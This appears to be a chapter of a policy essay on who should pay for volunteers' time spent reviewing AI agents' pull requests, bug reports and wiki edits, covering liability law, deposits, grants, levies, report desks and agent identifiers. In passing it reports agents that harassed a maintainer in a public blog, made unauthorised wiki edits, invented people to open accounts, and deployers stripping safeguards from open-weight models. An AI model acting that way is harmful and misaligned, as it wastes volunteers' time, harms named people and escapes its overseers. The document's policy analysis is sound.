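Ronald Coase pointed out in *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960) that if bargaining cost nothing, the parties would reach an efficient arrangement whoever initially held the legal right, although that right would affect who paid whom. A project may already refuse to read a stranger's work, so a deployer who values a review at more than $5 could offer to buy one. Aisle came close to such a bargain with curl by checking its own findings and writing some of the fixes.

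Coase knew that real bargaining is often expensive. Two strangers could easily spend more than $5 worth of time agreeing on a $5 payment, and a maintainer may not know who the deployer is.

The principles lead to different payers for the three jobs:

| Principle | Filtering poor work | Enforcing bot rules | Catching harmful conduct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whoever causes the cost pays | Deployer | Deployer, and arguably the community that made the rule | Deployer, or the developer if the model ignored reasonable instructions |
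| Whoever can avoid it most cheaply pays | Deployer | Developer and platform | Deployer or developer |
| Whoever benefits pays | Deployer, project and its users | Community and platform | Everyone who relies on the software or site |
| The parties bargain | Occasionally works | Works with deployers who identify themselves | Fails |

The easiest way to enforce bot rules is probably for the developer to build in, once, a label that identifies the bot, since otherwise volunteers have to work out which accounts are bots. Under Wikipedia's approval process, the deployer accepts a trial and takes responsibility for the bot in return for permission to edit. This arrangement can't work with an attacker, whose plan depends on the project not knowing about it.

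### Reviewers' attention as a shared pasture

Baltes, Cheong and Treude (2026), in *AI Slop and the Software Commons*, describe reviewers' time and expertise as a shared resource that individuals overuse. They borrow the ecologist Garrett Hardin's example of herders who share a pasture. Each herder keeps the profit from an extra animal, but all the herders share the damage from overgrazing, so they keep adding animals until they ruin the pasture. Similarly, a contributor gets the credit for an extra pull request, while reviewers and other contributors bear most of the burden.

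In the queue model from earlier, the project can review 40 items a week. If it receives 30 a week and somebody starts sending one more each week, each of the other 30 waits about two hours longer. If it already receives 38, the extra item delays each of the other 38 by three and a half days, or 19 weeks in total. The sender notices only their own one-week wait. A charge based on Pigou's principle would therefore have to be much higher at a busy project than at a quiet one.

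Baltes and colleagues base their account partly on 1,154 posts in which developers used the phrase "AI slop". One poster's team had 30 pull requests a day to divide among six reviewers. People who use that phrase are probably annoyed already, so the posts are better evidence of what the burden involves than of how common it is. Some of the posts also describe workplaces, where an employer pays for the reviewing.

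Hardin's shared pasture is an imperfect comparison. A herder who ruins the grass loses his own grazing, but a deployer whose agent exhausts one project's volunteers can send it to another project. A project can also refuse to admit agents, whereas Hardin's herders could not keep one another out.

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom found that many communities had avoided the overuse of shared resources that Hardin predicted by making and enforcing their own rules. Baltes and colleagues adapt her principles to software. Under their proposal, projects would tell contributors what evidence a change needs, such as a test that fails without the fix. Maintainers would return incomplete work, restrict people who repeatedly broke the rules, and give contributors a way to appeal. The same requirements would apply with or without AI, so maintainers would not have to guess whether a contributor had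 used it.

This approach suits people who expect to deal with one another again, as many of the farmers and fishers in Ostrom's research did, but it gives a project little power over an anonymous deployer. Volunteers also have to write the rules, apply them and hear appeals. Baltes and colleagues accept that projects can't do all this alone, and they ask the companies that make coding agents to attach a record of the agent's session to each pull request.

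### Deployers

A deployer starts the agent, chooses its task, and can check its output before anyone else sees it. Rahman and colleagues describe code review as an implicit social contract in which contributors make their changes easy to assess and reviewers give them attention in return. If a contributor leaves out the reasons or the testing, or won't maintain the code later, a reviewer has to make up for it, even if the change is correct. A maintainer quoted in GitHub's *Welcome to Maintainer Month* asked, "How much time should I spend on something that you didn’t spend any time ..."

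Making deployers pay is difficult because many are anonymous and some have no money. If a project can identify only one deployer in ten, a $3 charge costs deployers an average of 30 cents per request. The project would have to charge $30 to bring that average up to $3. An honest newcomer who gave their real name would then pay $30 every time, while most of the anonymous deployers would pay nothing.

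Some deployers also can't tell good code from bad, which weakens the argument that they can easily check what their agents write. But they can still spare volunteers the work of reviewing the code by not sending it.

Deployers may reasonably say that they did not expect serious misbehaviour, but being unable to predict what an agent will do gives them more reason to check on it. In the matplotlib case, the agent's personality file included a crude instruction not to be unpleasant, and Shambaugh writes on The Shamblog that he was most struck by how unremarkable the file was. However, the deployer had also given the agent a public blog and did not read its posts before they appeared.

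### Developers

A developer can change a model once and affect everyone who uses it. The developer could train the model to read a project's rules before contributing, identify itself, and refuse to publish personal attacks. Shambaugh's account gives some support to making developers bear the cost, because nobody seems to have used the elaborate tricks often needed to get past a model's safeguards. The makers of the agent software had some influence too, because OpenClaw's standard personality file included an instruction for agents to modify it.

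Whether the developer is the cheapest avoider depends on numbers that nobody has. Suppose a change to a model costs $1 million. The earlier rough estimate for unpaid reviewing across all agents on GitHub was $5.5 million a month, or $66 million a year, so the change would pay for itself in a year if it prevented about 1.5% of that cost. At the low estimate of $55,000 a month, it would not pay for itself within a year even if it eliminated the whole burden.

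Developers often can't tell what a deployer is doing. Researching a named person and publishing the results could be journalism or harassment, and a request to fix a bug looks the same whether the project welcomes agents or bans them. It is even harder to tell when a deployer switches between companies' models, as MJ Rathbun's did.

It is even harder to decide who should bear the cost for open-weight models. Their developers publish the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone can then run a copy on their own computer. The developer cannot monitor or withdraw those copies, and a deployer can retrain one to remove its safeguards. If only developers that supervise their models had to pay, careless deployers might switch to models that nobody supervises.

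Volunteers develop some agent software, so a rule that charged every developer for what strangers did with their software could move costs from one unpaid maintainer to another.

None of these difficulties applied to OpenAI's agents on DseWiki, because OpenAI both developed and deployed them. It had the logs, could stop the agents, and could easily have paid for the tens of hours of clean-up.

### Platforms

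A platform can detect that one account is sending similar requests to hundreds of projects, which a single maintainer may never see. It can also build a control once and offer it to every project. GitHub writes that it has "a responsibility to help you manage what comes through the door", and it is considering a setting that would require contributors to link a pull request to an existing issue. The case for having GitHub bear the cost is stronger than for a platform that only hosts projects, because GitHub also sells coding agents.

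A platform did not start the agent or choose its task, and platforms vary widely in size and funding. A rule that all platforms must pay would have charged Helmut Leitner, who runs DseWiki's service alone, for the conduct of OpenAI's agents. The Wikimedia Foundation is much larger, but it relies mainly on donations.

A platform that had to pay for every bad contribution would also have a reason to block too much. It would save money by turning away a newcomer it had doubts about, and lose little if that person would have become a good maintainer ten years later. It might demand identity documents from everyone, including volunteers who have good reasons to stay anonymous.

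### Communities

Volunteers don't owe anyone a review, and a project that publishes its code for free has already given something away. But a project can also close its pull requests with almost no effort, so the community could look like what Calabresi called the "cheapest cost avoider", the party that can most easily prevent the burden. Coase's approach adds another difficulty, because the burden of enforcing a community's own rule depends partly on the community's decision to have that rule.

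This calculation leaves out the people whom restrictions would exclude. Rahman and colleagues cite an earlier study of popular GitHub projects in which casual contributors made up 49% of all contributors but wrote only 1.7% of the changes. A project that excluded them would lose very little code at first, but it would turn away nearly half its contributors, some of whom might have become regulars. GitHub acknowledges that restrictions can fall hardest on first-time contributors acting in good faith.

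Volunteers agreed to help with a project or a community, and usually not to test a stranger's agent. Some people argue that volunteers have accepted the cost because they could stop at any time, but if they stop, people who depend on the software may have nobody else to check it.

### Product liability in the European Union

Most legal rules on compensation require a particular kind of harm, and the loss of time that a person would have given away for free does not fit them well. One such rule, the European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), makes manufacturers liable for defective software, including AI systems, without proof that they were careless. A company can be liable even for software it gives away as part of a commercial activity. Free and open-source software developed and supplied outside commercial activity is exempt, which protects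 many volunteer developers.

Only individuals can claim, and only for death or injury, damage to property, or the loss or corruption of data. Property used exclusively for professional purposes is excluded, as is data with any professional use. Financial loss alone is not enough. An hour spent rejecting an agent's pull request therefore does not qualify, even if the agent was clearly defective.

A volunteer might have a claim if an agent destroyed something. The rules cover the cost of restoring personal data, but there is no material loss if the victim can get it back at no cost. If someone spent several evenings restoring a hobby wiki from its page history, a court would have to decide whether that unpaid work is a cost. Harassment by an agent could also lead to a claim if it caused medically recognised psychological harm and the victim could show that the agent was defective.

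EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to adopt national laws that put these rules into effect. In September, only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had done so, and another twelve had drafts (Lanphear, Speier and Vandenberghe, 2026). In Austria, Leitner's country, the government had still not put a bill before parliament on 4 December (Januschewsky, *Neue Produkthaftung*, 2026). The rules apply only to products that reach the market after 8 December, so they would not cover the agents that edited DseWiki.

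Claimants whose damage qualifies will get help with proof. Lanphear and colleagues explain that courts can order a company to disclose evidence, and can presume a product was defective if technical complexity makes the defect excessively difficult to prove. These powers could help a volunteer who has seen only an agent's public posts.

In 2022, the European Commission also proposed separate liability rules for AI that would have made it easier to prove fault, but it withdrew them in 2025. *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes an October 2026 debate in which Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament asked for new rules. Kim van Sparrentak, a Green member, wanted them to cover testing and development, which is when several of the incidents described earlier took place. Opponents replied that the EU's AI Act was enough.

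### Disclosure under the AI Act

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the AI Act has required developers whose systems interact directly with people to design them so that those people know they are dealing with AI. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) count coding agents and social media bots among these systems, and add that an agent should also reveal the person it is acting for. A developer that can't predict whether its agent will interact with people should design it to identify itself whenever such interaction is reasonably likely.

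Disclosure of this kind would make rules about bots much easier to enforce and help volunteers find the deployer. But the guidelines are not binding, and Article 50 itself mentions only the fact that a person is dealing with an AI, so a court might not require an agent to name its deployer.

There are also several gaps that matter to volunteers:

- Private individuals who run an agent for purely personal, non-professional reasons are exempt from the deployer's duties. The developer still has to build in disclosure.
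- Source code does not need the hidden, machine-readable mark that Article 50 requires for other AI-generated text, and neither do comments within the code.
- A person who posts an agent's answer themselves is the one dealing with the volunteer, so the duty to announce an AI does not apply.
- Makers of free, open-source components are exempt if the component is not an AI system in its own right. It is debatable whether this covers agent software that comes without a model.

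The duty to mark other AI-generated content began in August for new systems. Systems already on the market had until 2 December, according to a press release from the European Commission (2026).

Under the AI Act, a company that uses an agent to publish text on matters of public interest must label the text as AI-generated, unless a person has checked it and somebody takes editorial responsibility. This rule probably covers many encyclopedia articles. The Act's stricter duties for deployers of high-risk systems have little bearing on pull requests because they concern areas such as employment and credit. The National Law Review reports that lawmakers have postponed many of these duties until 2 December 2027.

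A platform that only hosts other people's AI content is not a deployer under the Act, though the Commission encourages platforms to keep any labels on that content.

Public authorities can enforce these duties, and volunteers can complain to a national authority. The Act does not entitle volunteers to payment for their time, including time spent on a complaint.

### Negligence and defamation in the United States

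California's AB 316 took effect on 1 January 2026. According to the text in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*, someone who "developed, modified, or used" an AI cannot argue in their defense that it caused the harm autonomously. The law firm Baker Botts writes that some developers had tried this argument. In a case like MJ Rathbun's, a deployer could not escape a claim in California simply by saying that the agent had acted alone.

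The law removes one defence but does not create a new right to compensation. A defendant can still argue that the harm was unforeseeable or that someone else was partly to blame, so a deployer and a developer could each blame the other. The victim also still needs a valid claim, which would often be negligence. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* describes negligence as an injury caused by a lack of ordinary care. California courts generally do not award compensation for negligence that caused only financial loss, and a volunteer's lost time may not count even as financial loss.

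In a California case close to this question, Intel sued a former employee who had sent critical emails to thousands of its staff, partly because employees had spent time reading and dealing with them. In 2003, the state's Supreme Court ruled against Intel because the emails had not damaged its computers or interfered with how they worked, and lost working time did not count as harm to the computers. A similar claim over an agent that merely wasted a moderator's time would probably fail too, though a claim might succeed if the agent had overloaded a server.

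Defamation law could apply when an agent publicly attacks someone's reputation. In the United States, the victim usually has to prove that somebody published a false statement of fact and was at fault. An accusation of prejudice may count as opinion, while invented facts about what a person did are easier to challenge. A private individual generally has to prove at least negligence, but a public figure has to show that the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored that possibility. This would be difficult if the deployer had never read the statement.

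In 2025, OpenAI won a defamation case in Georgia over an accusation ChatGPT invented about a radio host. The journalist who received the answer did not believe it, and OpenAI had warned users about errors. But an agent's public blog post reaches readers who may not have seen such a warning. Platforms are harder to sue because Section 230, a federal law, protects them from most claims over what other people post.

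Even a successful defamation claim would compensate the victim mainly for reputational damage and distress, and would not cover the time spent reviewing the agent's code before the attack.

### Platform terms

Platforms can hold deployers responsible through their account terms. In 2025, GitHub's terms allowed a person to run an account for automated tasks if that person accepted the terms on its behalf and took responsibility for what it did. The terms did not allow bots to register accounts themselves. An agent that invented people and opened accounts for them, as one did at myNetwork, would have broken those terms.

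GitHub can suspend a deployer's account, but a maintainer is not a party to the agreement between GitHub and the deployer and would normally have no claim under it. Wikipedia's bot policy comes closest to compensating volunteers, because it requires the person running a bot in a trial to repair its mistakes. This saves other editors some work but does not compensate them for the time they spent finding the errors.

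### A split for each job

Deployers have the weakest excuse for leaving the cost of poor work with volunteers. They should bear the cost of checking their agents' work before sending it, and of the reviewing time they waste when they don't. A community should bear the cost of reviewing work that it invited and that meets its conditions, since it expects to benefit. Large commercial platforms should pay for tools that let volunteers reject all other submissions without reading them.

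The best argument against this split is that human beginners submit poor work too. Projects have long tolerated it because some beginners stay and become maintainers. Charging for wasted time could drive beginners away, while exempting newcomers would encourage deployers to open many new accounts.

For bot rules, developers and large platforms should pay for disclosure that works across many communities, because volunteers would need far more effort to identify agents themselves. Deployers who remove a label or use a false identity should bear the cost of finding them. Communities should be responsible for setting their own rules and handling unusual cases.

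Developers could fairly object that they would be paying for rules they had no part in making. Projects already disagree even about the wording of an AI label. Having communities choose from a few standard rules, such as "no agents" or "agents with a named person responsible", would address much of this objection, though communities would lose some freedom to make their own rules.

When an agent causes harm that both its deployer and its developer could have prevented, the two should share the cost. The victim should be able to recover the full amount from either, leaving them to divide it between themselves. EU product liability already works this way when a defective component makes a product dangerous. This rule would matter most when the deployer is anonymous or has no money. A developer should not have to pay for misuse of its model that it could not reasonably have prevented.

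Searching for harmful conduct and responding to it are separate expenses. Most careful reviews find no attack, so there is nobody to charge for them. The companies and governments that depend on the software have the best reason to pay for these reviews, and platforms should pay to preserve evidence and trace accounts.

The main danger of liability is that it would discourage companies from admitting what their agents did. Volunteers learned who was behind the myNetwork agent only because the AI Security Institute came forward. A company that expected a large bill might search its logs less thoroughly or say nothing. Charging companies less if they report promptly would reduce this problem, but a company that thought nobody could trace its agents would still expect to save money by staying silent.

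## Ways of paying for the work

Agreeing on who should pay does not get any money to volunteers. Somebody still has to collect it, often from people whose names nobody knows, and pass it to volunteers who may not want it. The main methods differ in who pays, what behaviour they change, and what they cost to run:

| Method | Who pays | What it changes | Main running cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refundable deposit | Deployers who waste a reviewer's time | Makes long shots unprofitable | Refunds and disputes |
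| Grant | Companies that choose to give | Little about how people use agents | Applications and reports |
| Data licence | Companies that buy a platform's content | Little about how people use agents | Contracts and sales staff |
| Public funding | Taxpayers | Lets projects do neglected maintenance | Applications and oversight |
| Levy | Developers, or their customers through higher prices | Depends on what the levy counts | Measuring activity and dividing the money |
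| Reporting desk | Developers | Stops a misbehaving agent sooner | Staff |
| Agent identifier | Developers | Makes deployers traceable | Issuing and checking identifiers |

### A deposit on each submission

The deposit began as a remedy for spam. *An Economic Response to Unsolicited Communication* (Loder, Van Alstyne and Wash, 2006) proposed letting people demand an "attention bond" from strangers who email them. The recipient sets the amount, and a stranger's message gets through only if the sender puts it up. After reading the message, the recipient keeps the money or returns it. Known senders pay nothing. Since senders know what their messages contain, the risk of losing the bond gives them a reason to hold back those the recipient won't want.

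The same arrangement could work for pull requests. Suppose acceptance is worth $20 to a contributor, who puts down $10 and loses it if the project rejects the work. If p is the chance of acceptance, submitting pays only when:

$20 × p > $10 × (1 − p), which means p > 1/3

On average, a contributor whose work succeeds half the time gains $5 per submission, while a deployer whose agent succeeds 5% of the time loses $8.50.

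A one-in-three threshold would be harsh on beginners, but maintainers can soften it by returning deposits for honest mistakes. If they keep a beginner's deposit for only one in ten rejections, submitting is worthwhile for the beginner when the chance of acceptance is above about 5%. A careless deployer who loses the deposit for nine in ten rejections needs a 31% chance.

In the simplest model that Loder and colleagues analyse, the best bond for everyone together equals the recipient's average loss per message. In the previous section's example, a review took $5 of a volunteer's time and the average request was worth $2 to the project, so the best bond would be $3, the same as the charge based on Pigou's principle. A project that keeps the deposits has a reason to set them too high. If the keenest deployer stood to gain $49.50 from a request, the bond that made the project the most money would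 be $26.25 in this model. The model treats the two sides' gains as unrelated, which is wrong for pull requests, so the exact figures matter less than the gap between them.

Much smaller deposits could still discourage slop. The deployer in that example made an average profit of 50 cents per request, and only 2% of the requests succeeded. A 51-cent deposit, forfeited on every rejection, would wipe out that profit but cover only about a tenth of the cost of each review.

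Two bug bounty platforms that work mainly with cryptocurrency projects already take deposits. Cantina's *Deposits for Bounty Submissions* explains that whoever offers a bounty sets the amount, and gives $100 as an example. At $30 an hour, that would pay for a little over three hours of a maintainer's time. Robinson told Axios that assessing a security report takes two to eight hours. Reporters get the deposit back if their finding is valid, or invalid but legitimate. They lose it for spam, for deliberately exaggerating how serious a flaw is, and for AI-generated reports. The rule on AI-generated reports is a weak point, because the platform has to decide whether AI wrote a report as well as whether the report was any good.

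Sherlock never returns a deposit for a bug that was already public. The company offering the bounty has to show where the bug was available before the report arrived. If the two sides disagree, both accept Sherlock's decision. Neither platform's rules include figures on whether deposits have reduced bad reports.

A deposit is a weaker deterrent when the reward is large. In *Bug Bounty Submissions Should Require Deposits*, Bram Cohen also suggests a $100 deposit, because AI has made it cheap to send reports with perhaps a 1% chance of success. But a 1% chance of a $10,000 reward is worth $100 on average, slightly more than the $99 the sender would lose on average from the deposit. The deposit would stop such reports only because running the AI also costs money.

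Open-source projects have been more reluctant. In a message to the curl mailing list in August 2025, Stenberg listed a deposit as a possible step if dropping the bounty did not help enough. He later wrote on daniel.haxx.se that curl would not charge for now because international payments are complicated, refunds and complaints make more work, and a fee would keep out some people who find real flaws.

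Someone without a bank card, or for whom $10 is a day's wages, may be unable to contribute. Projects could exempt people whom a maintainer has vouched for, or let a mentor put up the money. Exempting every new account would defeat the purpose, since a deployer can open as many as it likes.

Some recipients may also keep deposits dishonestly. Loder and colleagues give several reasons why most would not, including that recipients who return bonds gain a good reputation and that recipients compete for worthwhile senders. An open-source project that wants contributors to come back has similar reasons, but a fake one does not, and Cohen worries that scammers would set up bounties just to collect deposits. One of his readers suggests giving forfeited deposits to charity. Loder and colleagues also consider this because it removes the motive to cheat. However, volunteers would then get nothing for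 their time. A referee like Sherlock leaves the money with the recipient but has to pay staff to hear disputes. A critic writing in Internet and e-mail policy and practice expected a bond system for all email to cost billions of dollars and attract constant fraud. A platform that already handles payments could run its own bond system for much less.

Deposits do little to stop an agent with money and a harmful purpose. If getting malware into a popular project is worth $1 million to an attacker, risking a $10 deposit is worthwhile whenever the chance of success is above one in 100,000. The payment might help investigators trace the attacker, but Cantina takes its deposits in a digital currency, which an agent can hold without a bank account. Deposits are therefore better for filtering out poor work than for catching harmful conduct.

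### What AI companies have given

In January 2026, Anthropic gave the Python Software Foundation $1.5 million over two years, mainly for security. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic backs Python Software Foundation security work with $1.5 million*, the plans include tools that check every package when someone uploads it to PyPI, the site where programmers download Python code. At present, PyPI packages are mostly checked after someone reports a problem. Willison (2026) adds that the gift will also support the foundation's general work.

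The Linux Foundation (2026) announced larger gifts on 17 March, totalling $12.5 million, from Anthropic, Amazon's cloud business AWS, GitHub, Google, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI. Two of its security programmes, Alpha-Omega and the Open Source Security Foundation, manage the money. The Apache Software Foundation (2026), which supports hundreds of projects, received $1.5 million from Anthropic in April for infrastructure, security and community work.

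Only a little of this funding seems likely to buy reviewers' time. The Python tools may catch malware before a volunteer has to, but someone must still examine whatever the tools flag. Apache has long declined to pay people to develop its projects' software, so its gift will mostly help reviewers indirectly. ADMIN Magazine's *Linux Foundation Announces New Funding to Bolster Open Source Security* describes a plan to work with maintainers and fit new security tools into how their projects already operate. It also quotes a warning that grants alone will not solve the problem AI tools are causing for security teams.

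Some earlier grants did pay for people. Since 2023, Alpha-Omega has funded Seth Larson's job at the Python Software Foundation, which includes handling security reports. The Linux Foundation says Alpha-Omega has made more than 70 grants worth over $20 million, or very roughly $285,000 each. A grant of that size can pay someone's salary at a large organisation, but a lone maintainer who deals with false reports in the evenings is much less likely to apply for one.

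A smaller gift to ESLint, a tool that checks JavaScript code for mistakes, reaches reviewers more directly. ESLint (2026) reports that CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, donates $1,000 a month. ESLint pays its reviewers $80 an hour, so the donation would buy 12.5 hours of their time each month.

In the earlier illustration, reviewing agents' pull requests costs $5.5 million a month. At that rate, the whole $12.5 million would last a little over two months. It would last 19 years at the illustration's lowest value and about two days at its highest.

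Grants also give developers little reason to change their agents, because a donor gives the same amount whether its agents behave well or badly. Recipients may come to depend on the money. Zorz reports that the Apache Software Foundation brought in about $2.4 million in 2024, so Anthropic's gift equals 63% of a year's income. The $12.5 million is about 4% of the $292 million that the Linux Foundation brought in that year. A small foundation might hesitate to criticise a company that gives it so much, even if the company asks for nothing in return.

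### Data buyers, governments and levies

Wikipedia's text is free for anyone to reuse, but the Wikimedia Foundation sells faster and more convenient access through its Wikimedia Enterprise service. Google became a customer in 2022, and the foundation has since named Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and other companies as partners. The service brought in about $3.4 million in the year to June 2024, roughly 2% of the foundation's income. The money helps pay for servers and staff, and the foundation can use it to investigate agents, but editors remain unpaid.

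Reddit could share its data income with moderators. A tenth of the $140 million it earned mainly from data licensing in 2025, divided equally among 60,000 daily moderators, would give each $233 a year, or 64 cents a day. Paying volunteers carries a legal risk. The internet company AOL gave its chat room volunteers free accounts in return for set hours of work. Some sued in 1999, arguing that they were employees, and AOL eventually settled for $15 million.

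Governments can pay for work that benefits everyone and that no company wants to fund alone. In 2022 Germany set up the Sovereign Tech Fund, now part of its Sovereign Tech Agency, to pay for maintaining widely used open-source software. It committed more than €20 million in its first few years. In 2025 it also began paying individual maintainers through fellowships, which can cover routine reviewing as well as new features. Public money also suits the search for rare attacks, because there is usually nobody to charge for it.

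Public funding can come with conditions a community will not accept. In October 2025, the Python Software Foundation withdrew a $1.5 million proposal to the US National Science Foundation because the terms would have barred it from running diversity programmes. Willison was glad of Anthropic's gift partly because of that decision.

A levy would make contributions compulsory. Germany has charged one on recording equipment since the 1960s to compensate authors and musicians for private copying. To raise the illustrative $5.5 million a month from September's 110 million agent pull requests, a levy would have to charge five cents for each one, which a developer could easily collect from its customers.

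Such a levy would charge everyone for volunteer work that only some deployers cause. In the illustration, an assumed 1% of agents' requests reached unpaid reviewers, so 99% of the payments would come from requests that took none of the volunteers' time. If the levy applied only to the requests that reached reviewers, the charge would be $5 per request. This would discourage waste much better, but somebody would have to identify those requests. In either case, developers of open-weight models often cannot tell how many people are running their models, let alone bill them.

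Dividing the money would also be difficult. If projects received a payment for each agent request, a dishonest project could run its own agents and collect money for reviewing their requests. Payments based on how many people use a project would be harder to manipulate, but might give little to a small project overwhelmed by agents.

### Staff time and free tools

Companies can lend employees instead of giving money. WP Tavern's *ESLint Maintainers Share Challenges of Funding Open Source Utilities through Sponsorship* reports that companies including Google and Automattic have together pledged thousands of hours of labour a month to WordPress, software for building websites. Smaller projects such as ESLint rarely get such help. An employee who knows a project can do the same work as a volunteer reviewer, though the employer may want them to work on features it needs instead.

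Free software can reduce the work, but its benefits depend on how well it fits the project. GitHub is considering a tool that would compare contributions with a project's guidelines and show maintainers which to read first. Computing's *Bug bounty platforms battle rise in AI-slop reports* describes stricter vetting and AI filters at the bounty companies HackerOne and Bugcrowd. HackerOne's chief executive, Kara Sprague, warned against rejecting AI-generated reports outright, because many recent ones have been better.

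### A desk that answers reports

Volunteers who catch a misbehaving agent need someone to contact at the company whose model it uses. A developer could assign staff to accept reports from anyone, search the company's logs for the reported text or activity, and reply within a few days. They could confirm that the agent was using the company's model and that the company had stopped it, without naming the customer.

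Such a desk could have prevented most of the damage at DseWiki by answering within two weeks, because the moderator noticed the agents on 2 June and most of their edits came after 16 June. However, the moderator may have taken the posts for ordinary spam, and a volunteer often can't tell which company to ask. One desk shared by all developers could forward each report to the right company.

The cost would be modest for a large company. If an employee costs $200,000 a year, works 1,600 hours, and spends two hours on each report, a report costs $250 to investigate. Thirty hours of cleaning up a wiki would be worth $900 at $30 an hour. But a desk also has a queue, which people could flood with AI-written complaints or false accusations. Complaints could also go unanswered, as often happens with the "abuse@" email addresses that internet companies have by convention kept since the 1990s. A desk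 probably needs a published deadline and an outside body that checks whether the developer meets it.

### Identifiers for agents

Alan Chan and colleagues proposed attaching identifiers to AI systems in *IDs for AI Systems* (2024), so that people affected by a system could find out about it and seek help after an incident. On GitHub, for example, a developer could give each customer's agent a number, which the agent would attach to every pull request along with a digital signature. The project would check the signature against the developer's published key to confirm that the number is real. The developer would know which customer has that number, but the project would not.

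This would work like a car's number plate. Maintainers would not learn the deployer's name, but they could block every account that used the same number, and a reporting desk could find the right logs immediately. A platform could also collect deposits through the deployer's account with the developer, instead of taking payments from strangers one at a time.

Identifiers would have been less useful against MJ Rathbun, whose deployer switched between several companies' models, unless the agent software had supplied a single identifier for all of them. A deployer can also run an open-weight model without an identifier and pass the agent off as a person. A project could refuse agents that lack identifiers, but it would still have to recognise which contributors are agents. The system therefore helps most with careless deployers who are willing to follow rules, and with developers' own agents.

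### Whether pay drives volunteers away

Some people fear that payment will spoil a volunteer's enjoyment or sense of duty. The economists Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini tested this in *Pay Enough or Don't Pay at All* (2000) by giving 160 Israeli students a fixed fee to take a 50-question test. Students offered no further reward averaged 28.4 correct answers. Those also paid a tenth of a shekel (about three US cents) per correct answer averaged 23.1, while those paid one or three shekels averaged more than 34.

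In a second experiment, 180 school pupils collected for charity in pairs. Unpaid pairs collected an average of 239 shekels, pairs paid 1% of what they collected averaged 154, and pairs paid 10% averaged 219. In both experiments, small payments produced less effort than no payment, while larger ones restored most of the effort or increased it. The tasks were short, so the results are only a rough guide to work that people do for years, but they suggest that paying a Reddit moderator 64 cents a day could do more harm than good.

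For *A Fine Is a Price* (2000), Gneezy and Rustichini persuaded six day-care centres to fine parents who collected their children late, and compared them with four that had no fine. Late arrivals roughly doubled at the centres with fines and stayed high after the fines were dropped, perhaps because parents now saw lateness as something they could buy. A deployer who forfeits a $3 deposit may likewise feel entitled to waste a maintainer's time. But many anonymous deployers probably feel little guilt to begin with, and a deposit that covers the full cost of a review would at least leave the project no worse off.

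Evidence from open source is mixed. In *Incentivizing Innovation in Open Source* (2023), Annamaria Conti and colleagues studied GitHub Sponsors, which lets people send money to developers. Developers who joined the programme produced more after it began. But once they received a sponsorship of any size, they started fewer new projects and did less community work, though they did not code less. This is worrying for oversight because helping strangers is closer to community work than to coding, although sponsors were not paying specifically for that help.

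Paying some members of a project can also upset the others. In 2006, supporters of Debian, a version of Linux that volunteers maintain, raised money to pay two release managers to work full-time for a month each. Several unpaid developers objected and said they would do less work. The release was planned for December and came out the following April, though Debian had missed deadlines before.

ESLint reported in a 2020 review that its leading members' participation had slowly increased after it began paying them. It concluded that people are more willing to do work when others explicitly value it. There was no comparison group, so something else may have caused the increase.

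When work is unpleasant, people have less motivation for payment to undermine. A moderator who loves history may resent a few cents per answer but welcome a proper wage for an evening spent investigating suspected bots. Paying by the hour and letting people refuse the money would avoid many of the problems in these studies. Paying per item would also reward reviewers for hurrying.

### Why ESLint stopped paying contributors

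ESLint's *Retiring the contributor pool* (2026) describes a fund that paid outsiders for code, documentation or answering users' questions. The fund began in 2022 with $1,000 a month and later received 10% of the project's monthly income. ESLint paid outsiders $7,900 in 2022, $4,500 in 2023, $14,100 in 2024 and $24,680 in 2025.

The ESLint team considered the pool a success. Most first-time contributors had not heard of it, so it probably did little to attract them, but it encouraged some to return and introduced the project to many people who later joined the team. Nicholas Zakas, who created ESLint and wrote the announcement, says its growing cost was not the reason for ending it.

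The trouble started in 2025, when more AI-generated pull requests arrived. The team decided that these should not earn money, because the pool was meant to reward people for taking the time to learn about the project. It asked contributors to disclose their use of AI, but only some did. The team then tried to work out whether a person or an AI had written each pull request, which became harder as models improved.

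Other people began policing the payments too. Some commented on pull requests, insisting that AI had written them, while others searched the monthly payment reports for suspects or sent Zakas private warnings about particular accounts. He writes that this "took the joy out of the contributor pool". ESLint ended the pool immediately on 13 November 2026, with AI-generated requests dominating the project.

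The payments gave the team an extra reason to find out who had written each request, and the investigating wore people out. Even a well-funded project would have had this problem, as would a deposit scheme that penalises AI-written work as such. Zakas does not suggest that money made contributors less willing to help, so this case differs somewhat from what Gneezy and Rustichini found.

ESLint could have paid for every useful contribution, whether a person or an agent wrote it, but agents can produce contributions far more cheaply than people can, so most of the pool might have gone to deployers. Hourly pay for reviewers avoids the question of authorship because they do the work of reviewing either way. But it does not replace the pool as a way to bring in people who later join the team.
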